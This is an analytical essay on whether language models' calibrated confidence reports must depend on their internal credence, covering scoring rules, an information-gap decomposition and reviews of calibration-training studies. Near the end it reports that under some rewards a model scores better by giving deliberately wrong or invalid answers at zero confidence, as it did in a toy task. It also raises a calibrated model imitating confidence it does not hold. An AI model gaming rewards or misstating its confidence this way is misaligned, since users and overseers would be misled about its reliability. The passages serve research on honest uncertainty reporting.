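# When calibrated confidence reports must depend on a language model's internal credence

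## Confidence reports, outcomes and internal credence

A confidence report is a language model's statement of how likely its answer is to be correct. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia and how sure the model is, and the model might answer "Canberra, 95% sure." People use these numbers to decide which answers to accept and which to check. Often they have no other information to use, because many commercial systems do not reveal the probabilities that the model computes.

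A model's report of 70% confidence can match the outcomes, meaning that the model is right about 70% of the time when it gives that number. It can also match the model's internal credence, meaning that the number reflects how uncertain the model is about this particular answer. Whether a model can keep doing well on outcomes without its reports reflecting its own uncertainty depends on how we score the outcomes and on what an observer could work out from the questions alone.

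Each case starts with a question and the model's answer. Correctness, Y, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The report, R, is the confidence the model states, as a number from 0 to 1. The outside features, Z, are what an observer can learn from the question and answer alone, such as topic, format and wording. The internal credence, C, is the model's degree of confidence in the answer, in whatever form the model represents it.

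Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, asked GPT-3 for the remainder when 23 is divided by 4. It answered 3 and put its confidence at "medium", which they counted as 0.5. The answer is correct, so Y is 1, and R is 0.5. Z includes the fact that this is a remainder problem with a two-digit number. C, the model's internal credence, is not in the text and has to be estimated.

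Outcome calibration is a condition on Y and R:

E[Y | R = r] = r, for every report r that the model gives.

A model is calibrated if, for each report r, a share r of the answers it gives with that report are correct. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and reports 0.9 on fifty and 0.6 on the other fifty. It is calibrated if 45 of the first fifty answers and 30 of the second fifty are correct. Real models are often badly calibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model was right on only 70% of the answers it gave with a report of 0.93.

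Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single wrong answer reported at 0.7 confidence is not evidence of miscalibration, since three in ten such answers should be wrong. The condition for calibration does not include the model's internal credence, C.

### Three stand-ins for internal credence

Nobody can observe a model's internal credence C directly, and it may not exist. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, take credences to be mental states that correspond to degrees of confidence in propositions. They find it plausible that language models have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive, and warn that even if models do, the usual techniques may fail to measure them. Experimenters use three proxies for C.

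Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer, given the text before them. It measures uncertainty about a string, so, as Lin and colleagues point out, a claim that can be phrased in many ways may have a low probability in each phrasing even if the model is certain of the claim. Token probability also varies with the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five models fixed and measured their token probabilities after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, so rescaling one set of probabilities would not reproduce the other.

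Measuring agreement across repeated samples avoids the problem of phrasing. The experimenter asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in how it words its answers, and counts how often the answers agree in meaning. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, drew 20 further answers to each question and took the share that did not contradict the original one, so "1961" and "August 4, 1961" count as agreeing on a birth date. This method measures how stable an answer is, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all 20 samples.

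The remaining stand-in is the output of a probe, a simple formula that the experimenter fits to predict a label from the model's hidden activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its next token. What a probe measures depends on the label. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict how often a model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts, and its output correlated with that accuracy at 0.80. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained theirs to predict whether the model's sampled answers would disagree, so it predicts the agreement measure and is not directly tied to correctness. The experimenters fitted the formula in both studies, so its predictions don't establish whether the model itself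 uses the same quantity.

When the model repeats a popular misconception, the three measures can give completely different results. The sampled answers all agree on the error. Token probability depends on how many ways there are to phrase it. A probe trained on correctness may give a low figure if errors of that sort are detectable in the activations.

### What "tracking" can mean

Someone who claims that a model's report tracks its credence may have any of four relations in mind.

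Correlation is the least demanding relation. It requires only that, over all the model's answers, the report R tends to be higher where the credence C is higher. Suppose a model has higher credence in its geography answers than in its chemistry answers, and its reports follow a rule that somebody else wrote, 0.9 for geography and 0.6 for chemistry. R and C are then correlated, although the rule doesn't use C.

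This effect can account for much of an observed correlation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option in 30 models and eight classification tasks. When they averaged both quantities for each combination of task, model and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48. Across individual answers within a combination, the mean correlation was 0.135. Ghosh and colleagues found a stronger case of the same effect, though only in small models of a single family. Stated confidence and their probe's output correlated at 0.086 over the pooled answers. After they recalibrated each signal separately for every pairing of model and question set, the correlation rose to 0.83, which they attributed mostly to some pairings being harder than others.

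A stricter relation is positive correlation between report and credence among cases with the same outside features, or Cov(R, C | Z = z) > 0. The geography-and-chemistry rule fails this test because it gives the same report for every geography question. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues apply a similar standard to self-reports of all kinds. They argue that a model with privileged access to its own state should report on that state better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. They tested models' reports of their temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), these reports followed the style of the generated text, which any reader can see, rather than the actual setting.

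How strict the relation is depends on which features Z includes. If Z contained every word the model had processed, fixing Z would fix the activations, and C would have no variation left to correlate with anything. So Z has to be a list that some actual observer would use, and different observers will use different lists.

R causally depends on C if changing C changes R while the question and answer stay the same. Correlation within Z does not establish this, because some other internal quantity, such as how familiar the names in the question are, might affect both the credence and the report. Comsa and Shanahan make the causal link central to their definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which counts a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. *A mechanistic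 study of language model introspection* (2026) calls the causal part "grounding".

Showing causation requires an intervention. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) took the activations at the line break just after an answer and replaced them with activations from another case, in which the model's confidence was much higher or lower. The stated confidence moved towards that of the other case, although the question and answer had not changed. The researchers could also decode correctness and stated confidence from parts of the network where interventions did not change the report, so activations can contain information that does not affect the stated confidence. The swap is good evidence that reports depend on an internal state, but calling that state the model's credence requires further argument.

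The last of the four is equality, which means that R = C in every case. Such reports are faithful even if the credence is inaccurate. For example, a model that is certain of a falsehood reports faithfully when it states 100%.

A model's credence can cause its confidence report without equaling it. If a model always reports half its credence, for example, the two are equal only when the credence is zero. They can also be equal without a causal link. If a model's credence happened to depend on topic alone, a rule based on topic could produce the right number every time. A model could also be consistent on its own scale, using "perhaps" where a person would say "almost certainly". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within one task, each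 hedging phrase corresponded to a fairly steady level of internal confidence. Between tasks, the levels drifted, and the levels for different phrases were close together.

### Measuring faithfulness

Yona and colleagues proposed the standard measure of how close reports come to equality. For a set of answers it is

faithfulness = 1 − mean |R − C|.

The measure is designed for answers in ordinary prose, so it replaces R with "decisiveness", the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. It uses agreement across samples for C. An answer with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7.

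This formula does not include Y, and the condition for outcome calibration does not include C. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in every answer and gets 60% of them right. If it always reports 0.9, its faithfulness is a perfect 1, but its reports are 0.3 too high. If it always reports 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated, but its faithfulness falls to 0.7. No report can meet both standards until the model's credence improves. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) distinguish "factual" from "faithful" calibration, and they found that techniques for improving factual calibration can worsen faithful calibration. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), however, uses "faithfulness" for the match between expressed confidence and correctness in single cases, which is a standard about outcomes.

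A model that always writes with full decisiveness scores exactly its average internal confidence on this measure, so a model that is usually confident scores high without adjusting its wording to its confidence. Yona and colleagues noticed this and added a version that gives equal weight to every level of internal confidence from 0 to 1. Constant decisiveness scores 0.5 on this version. Five models from OpenAI and Google scored between 0.52 and 0.57 without special instructions, and the best result with a prompt that asked for hedging was 0.70.

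Even the corrected version can give a high score to reports that do not depend on the credence at all. A model that expressed 0.5 about everything would score 0.75 if its credences were spread evenly from 0 to 1, because their average distance from 0.5 would be 0.25. That score is above the best result in the study. A high average closeness is therefore weak evidence that reports track credence unless the reports also change with the credence from case to case.

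### The calibrated imitator

Lin and colleagues raise the corresponding problem for outcome calibration in a remark about honesty. They call a model honest if it can communicate everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent any of it. They observe that a calibrated model can still be dishonest in a certain way, since it could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated individual whose beliefs it does not share.

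Lin and colleagues doubted that GPT-3 was copying human confidence, because its strengths and weaknesses in arithmetic are unlike a person's, so a person's confidence would fit its record badly. This is a fair reply if the model is copying someone's reports about their own ability, but it does not cover copying from an observer who has recorded how often the model is right on addition and on multiplication. Lin and colleagues made their own training labels in much this way, from GPT-3's accuracy on each type of problem. A model that copied the observer's figures would report confidence that fits its own record, and the figures would depend only on the type of question.

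We can call the imitator's policy feature-based because it sets confidence reports using only outside features. A state-based policy uses the model's internal state about the answer at hand. A small invented quiz is enough to show when we can use outcomes to tell the two policies apart.

Half the questions in the quiz are about history and half are about sport. On each question the model is in one of two internal states, "strong" or "weak". On both topics, it answers correctly 90% of the time in the strong state and 30% of the time in the weak state. The topics differ in how often each state occurs.

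| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of history questions | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Share of sport questions | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Chance of a correct answer, either topic | 90% | 30% |

The topic is the outside feature Z, which anyone can see, while the state is internal. In the simplest version of the quiz, the model's credence C is accurate, so it is 0.9 in the strong state and 0.3 in the weak one. The topic is an imperfect clue to the state, since the model is in the weak state on a quarter of the history questions and in the strong state on a quarter of the sport questions. For anyone who knows the state, the topic gives no further information about whether an answer is right. A strong-state answer about Waterloo is as likely to be right as one about Wimbledon. A feature-based policy can assign one number to history questions and another to sport questions, while a state-based policy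 can assign different numbers to two history questions.

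## When a strictly proper score requires the internal state

A model taking this quiz could report 0.6 on every question, because it gets 60% of them right. It could instead report its success rate on each topic, 0.75 for history and 0.45 for sport. It could also report 0.9 in the strong state and 0.3 in the weak one. All three policies are perfectly calibrated, so calibration alone does not require the model to use its state. The policies differ in refinement, which is how well the reports separate answers likely to be right from those likely to be wrong.

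The Brier score is the mean squared difference between report and correctness, E[(R − Y)²], and lower is better. It measures both calibration and refinement. If a model reports r on answers that are right with probability r, its average penalty is r(1 − r). Reporting 0.6 throughout therefore gives a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reporting the topic figures gives a score of 0.2175, the average of 0.75 × 0.25 and 0.45 × 0.55. Reporting the state figures gives a score of 0.15, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, since each state covers half the questions.

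The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that its expected value is best only when the report equals the probability of correctness given the information used. Suppose an answer is right with probability p. The expected penalty for reporting r is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²,

and only r = p brings the last term to zero. Other measures lack this property. Under the absolute difference |R − Y|, a model that is right 75% of the time does best by reporting 1, with an average penalty of 0.25 against 0.375 for an honest 0.75. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual summary of calibration, is the average distance between the reports in each band and the share of correct answers in that band. It is zero for the model that reports 0.6 on everything.

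### The information gap

Let Q be the probability that an answer is correct given both the outside features and the credence, so Q = E[Y | Z, C]. In the quiz, Q is 0.9 in the strong state and 0.3 in the weak one. For any feature-based policy r(Z),

E[(Y − r(Z))²] = E[(Y − Q)²] + E[(Q − r(Z))²].

Expanding the square also gives a cross term, 2E[(Y − Q)(Q − r(Z))]. This term is zero, because once Z and C are fixed, Q − r(Z) is a constant and Y equals Q on average. E[(Y − Q)²] is the score of a policy that reports Q every time, and no policy that uses only Z and C can beat it. E[(Q − r(Z))²] is the cost of ignoring the credence. The policy keeps this cost as low as possible by reporting the average of Q among cases with the same features, which is the model's success rate on such cases. The cost that remains is the variance of Q around that average:

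information gap = E[Var(Q | Z)].

On history questions, Q takes two values 0.6 apart, with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Its variance is the squared distance between the values times the product of the probabilities, 0.36 × 0.1875 = 0.0675. Sport questions have the same variance because the two probabilities are swapped. This variance equals the difference between the two scores, 0.2175 − 0.15 = 0.0675.

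Every feature-based policy scores worse than the optimum by at least the information gap. A model that scores 0.17 on the quiz is within 0.02 of the optimum of 0.15, which is less than the gap, so its reports must depend on something besides the topic. Randomness wouldn't help a feature-based policy, because a policy that chooses between reports by tossing a coin scores the average of the policies it chooses between. A score of 0.22 doesn't show that a model ignores its internal state, because the model may be using that state badly.

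The log score, whose penalty is −log R for a right answer and −log(1 − R) for a wrong one, gives a similar result. The gap is I(Y; C | Z), the conditional mutual information between correctness and credence. It measures how much the credence reduces uncertainty about correctness once the features are known. With natural logarithms, the best topic-based policy in the quiz scores 0.625 and the best state-based one 0.468, a gap of 0.157. The size of the gap depends on the score, but for every strictly proper score it is zero only if Q is the same in all cases with the same features.

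Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, prove the general statement, which they call a chain decomposition. For any proper score, the expected loss of a predictor that uses only part of the available information is the sum of three amounts: its excess loss over the best predictor with the same partial information, the reduction in loss that the full information would bring, and the uncertainty that would remain even with full information.

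The idea is much older than this proof. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, gives the Brier version and credits Murphy and Winkler with noticing in 1977 that forecasts can be right on average within each group and still lose accuracy by grouping unlike cases together. Kull and Flach later named this "grouping loss", and Tasche suggests calling it "information gap loss". Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, express this loss as a generalized variance for any proper score. In their example, a calibrated classifier assigns a 0.6 risk of cancer to a group of patients, although everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of the other do.

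Perez-Lebel and colleagues study the information that a classifier loses when it compresses its inputs into a single score. The algebra is the same for confidence reports, where the partial information is the outside features and the full information adds the model's credence. In both settings, nobody observes Q for a single case. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore sort cases into regions and measure how the success rate varies between regions, which misses any variation inside them. Sorting a real model's answers into a few levels of credence would likewise give only a lower bound on its information gap.

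### When the gap is zero

The gap vanishes if the features determine the state. Suppose the model is in the strong state on every history question and in the weak state on every sport question. The topic-based and state-based policies then both report 0.9 for history and 0.3 for sport, so they receive the same score under any outcome scoring rule, strictly proper or not. One model might compute its reports from its credence while another looks up the topic, and no number of right and wrong answers would distinguish them. An intervention on the models' activations, like the swap that Kumaran and colleagues performed, could still tell them apart.

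The gap also disappears if the state adds no information about correctness once the features are known. Suppose the two states occur as often as in the original quiz, but the model gets 75% of history questions and 45% of sport questions right in either state. Its credence still varies between 0.9 and 0.3, but within each subject this variation no longer helps predict whether an answer is correct. The best policy reports 0.75 for history and 0.45 for sport. A model that reported its credence would get a Brier score of 0.285 instead of 0.2175, and since lower scores are better, training on the Brier score would train it to stop using its state in its reports.

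Between these extremes, the gap is proportional to the square of the difference between the success rates. If the model were right 65% of the time in the strong state and 55% in the weak one, with the original mixture of states, the gap would be 0.01 × 0.1875, or about 0.002. The best policy would still use the state, but a model that ignored it would score only slightly worse.

### Using the credence without reporting it

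The quiz model's credences have been accurate so far. Suppose instead that it is overconfident, with a credence of 0.99 in the strong state and 0.60 in the weak one, but its success rates are still 90% and 30%.

| Policy | Reports | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.99 in the strong state, 0.60 in the weak | 0.199 |
| Recalibrated | 0.90 in the strong state, 0.30 in the weak | 0.150 |
| Topic-based | 0.75 on history, 0.45 on sport | 0.2175 |

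The faithful policy scores 0.049 worse than the recalibrated one, which is the mean squared difference between credence and success rate, (0.09² + 0.30²)/2. The recalibrated reports depend entirely on the credence but never equal it. Under a strictly proper score, a model therefore gets a better score by reporting 90% when its credence is 99%.

The recalibrated policy scores about 0.81 on Yona and colleagues' measure of faithfulness and the topic-based policy 0.77, although only the recalibrated policy uses the credence. The Brier score separates the two policies more clearly.

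Faithful reports can also score worse than topic-based ones, whenever the mean squared difference between C and Q exceeds the information gap. If the credence in the weak state were 0.80, faithful reports would score 0.279, which is worse than the topic figures and even than reporting 0.6 on everything. Pressure to improve the score therefore pushes a badly overconfident model away from stating its credence.

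The best-scoring reports don't have to rise with the credence. If a model had higher credence in the cases where it was more often wrong, the best policy would be to report lower confidence in those cases. If a score falls within the gap, the reports vary with something internal among cases that look alike from outside, but they may not be positively correlated with the credence, let alone equal to it.

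### Signals other than the credence

A model's credence may not reflect all the information the model has about whether it is correct. Suppose that, in the earlier example with accurate credences of 0.9 and 0.3, the model also registers whether the names in a question appeared often in its training data. On both topics, the names are familiar in every strong case and in half of the weak ones. In the weak state, the model gets 50% of questions right if the names are familiar and 10% if they are not, which averages to the same 30%. Its credence does not depend on familiarity and stays at 0.3.

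The best policy now reports 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 and scores 0.13. It gives different reports in two weak cases with the same credence. A policy that used only topic and familiarity, ignoring the credence, would report 0.84 for history questions with familiar names, 0.66 for sport questions with familiar names and 0.1 for everything else. It would score 0.151, almost exactly the same as a policy that used only the credence.

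A good score therefore points to the credence in particular only if the credence captures all the information in the model's internal state about whether its answer is correct. Formally, Y must be independent of the rest of the internal state given Z and C. Under that assumption, reports that don't vary with the credence among cases with the same features carry no information about correctness beyond those features, so they can't beat the topic figures. Reports that do beat them must vary with the credence, though the cause might be another signal that rises and falls with it.

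### From the best policy to a trained model

The derivation describes the best possible policy, which training may not produce. One reason is that the training objective has to be strictly proper, and developers often add terms to it. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) asks a model for its confidence in its answer, R, and in its reasoning, S. It starts from a Brier-based reward and subtracts a penalty proportional to (R − S)² for right answers and to S² for wrong ones. If both penalties have weight λ and an answer is right with probability p, the best value of R is p/(1 + λp(1 − p)), or about 0.48 when λ = 1 and p = 0.6. The best report still rises with p, so it would still depend on any internal state that affects p, but it is no longer calibrated.

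The model also needs access to the state when it produces the report. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to state confidence in answers from GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. The Llama model sees only text, so it has no access to GPT-4o's state beyond what the text shows. Averaged over five question sets, its calibration error was 0.097, against 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and it was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This shows that training with a Brier-type objective can produce better reports from text alone than the answering model's own. It doesn't establish that outside features are enough for the best score, because GPT-4o had no such training. Access is more plausible when a model reports on its own answers, but it isn't automatic, because the network may hold useful information in a form that never affects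 the report.

Enough data and successful optimization are further conditions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried a reward based on a risk threshold t stated in the prompt. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −t/(1 − t). An ideal model would answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeded t. The trained model's refusal rate barely responded to t, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. The researchers attributed this to noise from drawing a new threshold for each training example.

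Training and testing both use single right or wrong outcomes, so their results are noisy. In the original quiz, the expected scores of the best topic-based and state-based policies differ by 0.0675. A test of 100 questions would usually detect this gap, since the standard error of the measured difference is about 0.02. Detecting a gap of 0.002 would take several thousand questions. If the gap is smaller than the typical error remaining after training, a model that ignores its state can score as well as models whose reports depend on it.

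Finally, the derivation assumes the answers are fixed, but many training methods let the model change them too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model can then score better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, minus the log-score penalty for its confidence report. A deliberately wrong answer with a report of 0 earns 0, and an honest attempt earns less than that on average unless its chance of being right is above about 0.65.

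The same problem appeared in a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next one, but could also give an invalid answer. Under the log-score reward, the model gave the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question. Its accuracy and calibration error were both zero, and its Brier score was perfect because choosing an answer that was sure to be wrong left no uncertainty to report. With a Brier penalty instead, the model made real predictions and got 34.4% right.

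### What the theorems behind four training methods establish

Several research groups have used strictly proper scores to train language models and offered proofs that this training produces calibrated confidence. Three of the four methods below use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that its outputs earn a higher numerical reward.

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". The reward is

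Y − (R − Y)².

The theorem assumes that each possible answer has some probability of being correct. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence R equals that probability. If every answer is reported this way, the one most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward. This second result requires a bounded score, so it holds for the Brier penalty but not for the log penalty.

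Wu and colleagues reach their reward by another route. They imagine users with different tolerances for error, represented by a threshold t between 0 and 1. The model answers if its stated confidence is at least t and abstains otherwise. It earns 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. Averaging over all thresholds with equal weight gives

2RY − R².

Y is either 0 or 1, so Y² equals Y and this expression is identical to the RLCR reward. Wu and colleagues note that the reward is strictly proper, meaning its expected value is highest when R = E[Y].

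Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the log score. Their reward is

log R for a right answer, and log(1 − R) for a wrong one,

with a limit that prevents infinite penalties. They generate the answer first and train only the confidence report, so the model cannot gain by answering badly. Their proposition is that the expected reward for each sample is highest when R = p*, where p* is the probability of correctness.

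ConfTuner uses ordinary fine-tuning. The model assigns probabilities q₀, q₁, ..., q_N to the possible confidence words, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and Li and colleagues minimize

Σ qᵢ(Y − i/N)².

The loss is the average Brier penalty over the reports the model might give. By the theorem, the loss on a fixed question is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence word nearest to its chance of answering correctly. If that chance is 0.667, for instance, the best report is 67.

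All four results rest on the fact that the best report under a strictly proper score is the probability of correctness given the information used. They differ in what that information is. In ConfTuner's theorem, it is the question alone. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" in seven out of ten runs and "Sydney" in the other three. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.7, so the report that minimizes the theorem's loss is 70 for either answer, even though the model may have far less credence in "Sydney". An outside observer who had recorded the model's success rate on the question could supply the same number. In practice, the confidence word comes after the answer, so a trained model can distinguish the two cases, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

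*Rewarding Doubt* is the only one of the four that mentions the model's state. Bani-Harouni and colleagues define p* as the likelihood of correctness "given the model's internal knowledge state". But in their formal description of the training problem, the available information is the question, the answer and any confidence tokens already produced. The proof treats p* as a fixed number, sets the derivative p*/R − (1 − p*)/(1 − R) to zero and obtains R = p*, so it doesn't depend on where p* comes from. If p* were set to 0.75 for every history question, the same steps would prove that 0.75 is the best report for those questions.

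The RLCR theorem does not specify what information the predictor has. Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that once a model has answered, the answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 0 or 1. They add that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain. The theorem therefore holds for whatever information the predictor has, whether that is the topic or the full internal state. Wu and colleagues write E[Y] without conditioning on anything. Taken literally, this is the model's overall success rate, which is 0.6 in the quiz.

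Whether a theorem bears on credence depends on what information it conditions on. If it conditions only on outside features, a feature-based policy attains the optimum it describes. If it also conditions on the internal state, the optimum is Q, and a feature-based policy falls short by the information gap, if there is one. None of the four proofs shows that the gap is positive. Even a theorem about Q would not be a theorem about faithful reports, because the overconfident quiz model would reach the optimum by reporting 0.9 while its credence was 0.99.

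### What the four methods achieved

AUROC is the usual measure of how well reports separate right from wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher report than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives results on the kind of question used in training. For RLCR and behavioral calibration, "before" is a model trained with a reward for correctness alone. For the other two methods, it is the original model.

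| Method | Model and questions | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Qwen2.5-7B, questions needing several documents (HotpotQA) | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Llama-3-8B, trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.35, 0.02 | 0.59, 0.86 |
| ConfTuner | Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.48, 0.04 | 0.69, 0.74 |
| Behavioral calibration | Qwen3-4B, competition math (BeyondAIME) | 0.56, 0.18 | 0.79, 0.90 |

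We can learn little about internal states from the large falls in calibration error. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado point out that stretching or squeezing reports without changing their order can correct calibration while leaving AUROC essentially unchanged. Much of ConfTuner's improvement on HotpotQA could come from such rescaling, since its calibration error fell by more than 90% while its AUROC rose by only 0.05. *Rewarding Doubt* reports a rise in AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, which rescaling alone could not produce, so the trained reports must contain information about correctness that the original ones lacked.

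You can't tell from AUROC alone where this information comes from. In the quiz, the topic-based policy has an AUROC of 0.66 and the state-based policy 0.81, so a model can do well above chance without using its state. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 could come from either source. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions. Missing evidence makes a wrong answer more likely, and anyone who reads the prompt can notice that it is missing.

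RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, with 62.1% of answers right. A constant report of 0.621 would have scored about 0.235. Varying the reports therefore improved the score by about 0.025, and outside features may account for some or all of that improvement.

A more direct comparison is with a separate model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict, from only the text of a question and its worked solution, whether the answer was right. On math, this model did better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.15 against 0.17. On unfamiliar kinds of question, RLCR did better, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.55. The comparison is imperfect because the separate model judged the answers of a differently trained system. Still, the math result gives no reason to think RLCR's reports contained information that a careful reader of the solution could not have found.

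Bani-Harouni and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that training enables the model to use internal information about truthfulness. A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.82, slightly below that of the trained reports. This is compatible with their interpretation, but they did not compare either figure with that of a predictor given only the question and answer. Experiments on what trained reports depend on have to include that comparison, because the information gap is the difference between predictors that use the model's internal information and predictors that have only the question and answer. Outside trivia, their method reduced calibration error from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but left it at about 0.29 on commonsense questions.

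Lee and Lee compared RLCR and behavioral calibration by training models on math with each method. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods roughly halved the calibration error on math, from 0.32 to 0.16 and 0.17, and raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.76 and 0.71. With Qwen2.5-7B, behavioral calibration cut the error from 0.40 to 0.23, but AUROC was 0.50. The model's reports had become less overconfident but did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although the best policy under the reward would use any information the model had about correctness.

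## How the choice of reference class changes the requirement

A model is calibrated or miscalibrated only relative to some set of cases, called the reference class. A model that reports 0.6 for every question in the quiz is calibrated over the whole quiz but underconfident on the history questions, because it gets 75% of them right. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, Llama 3 was calibrated only in English, so an English test would not have revealed its miscalibration in the other languages. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, point out that scores can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be too high for citations to theorems in functional analysis, if they are too low for the capitals of US states.

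Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe calibration as relative to an information level. A model can be calibrated over coarse reference classes without using its internal state. If the classes depend on that state, calibrated reports have to vary with it. Calibration over the finest classes requires more information than any internal state could provide.

### Labels that average over a class

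A developer can build a reference class into the training labels. Lin and colleagues divided 21 arithmetic tasks into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format. They tested GPT-3 on 100 questions from each sub-task and labeled every answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that sub-task. They acknowledge that this can produce poor labels. For example, the answer "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low-confidence label because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. A report of 0.99 would be closer to the outcome, and probably to GPT-3's credence, but further from the label.

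Suppose we train the quiz model on labels of this kind and penalize the squared distance between report and label. The label is 0.75 on every history question and 0.45 on every sport question, so the topic-based policy has a loss of zero. On history questions, the state-based policy is 0.15 away from the label three-quarters of the time and 0.45 away otherwise, so its mean squared distance is 0.0675. It has the same loss on sport questions.

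This penalty equals the information gap. The state-based policy is worse by 0.0675 when we score reports against topic averages, the same amount by which it is better when we score them against single outcomes. The two amounts are equal whenever the labels are the success rates for each set of outside features, because both are the variance of Q among cases with the same features.

Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-3 in a way that avoids the problem. They labeled each answer true or false and trained the probability of the word "True" with the log score. These labels are noisier than averages, but they do not fix a reference class in advance, so the best report can draw on any information the model has.

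Average labels make a feature-based policy optimal, but they don't determine which policy a model learns. For example, a model might estimate how hard a sub-task is from its own uncertainty about the specific question.

### Subgroups in the answers of real models

Grouping loss is the accuracy lost by giving the same report to unlike cases, so it measures how much a coarse reference class can hide. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) estimated it for language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. They asked small open models for people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of pieces of music, using about 10,000 facts of each kind from YAGO, a public knowledge base. They measured confidence both from the number the model stated and from agreement across repeated samples.

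On birth dates, Mistral-7B's agreement-based confidence was close to its accuracy overall. It was still satisfactory for American and French people taken separately, but far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The researchers also sorted questions by the popularity of their subjects, measured by the number of links from other Wikipedia pages. The models were more overconfident about obscure subjects than famous ones.

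A person would think to group questions by nationality or popularity. To find other groups, the researchers fitted a decision tree that used the model's top-layer activations for each question to group questions with similar errors in confidence. They then compared ordinary calibration, which fits a single curve that converts old confidence into new, with "reconfidencing", which fits a separate curve for each of eight groups from the tree.

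The table gives the results for composers, where the grouping loss was largest. Some of the study's Brier scores exceed 1, which implies that each is the sum of the squared errors for "right" and for "wrong" and would be half as large if calculated as in the quiz.

| Model and source of confidence | Brier score: original, calibrated, reconfidenced | Grouping loss: original, calibrated, reconfidenced |
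|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, stated | 0.87, 0.30, 0.29 | 0.021, 0.021, 0.014 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | 1.28, 0.34, 0.27 | 0.096, 0.091, 0.009 |
| LLaMA-7B, agreement | 0.59, 0.34, 0.27 | 0.047, 0.088, 0.009 |
| Mistral-7B, agreement | 0.24, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.010, 0.011, 0.000 |

Most of the improvement in the Brier score came from ordinary calibration, because the original confidence was far too high. But ordinary calibration barely reduced the grouping loss, and for LLaMA-7B's agreement scores the estimated loss nearly doubled. A correction based only on the original confidence cannot separate two cases with the same confidence, and it can increase the grouping loss by giving one number to cases that used to have different ones. Reconfidencing removed most of the measured grouping loss in three of the four rows.

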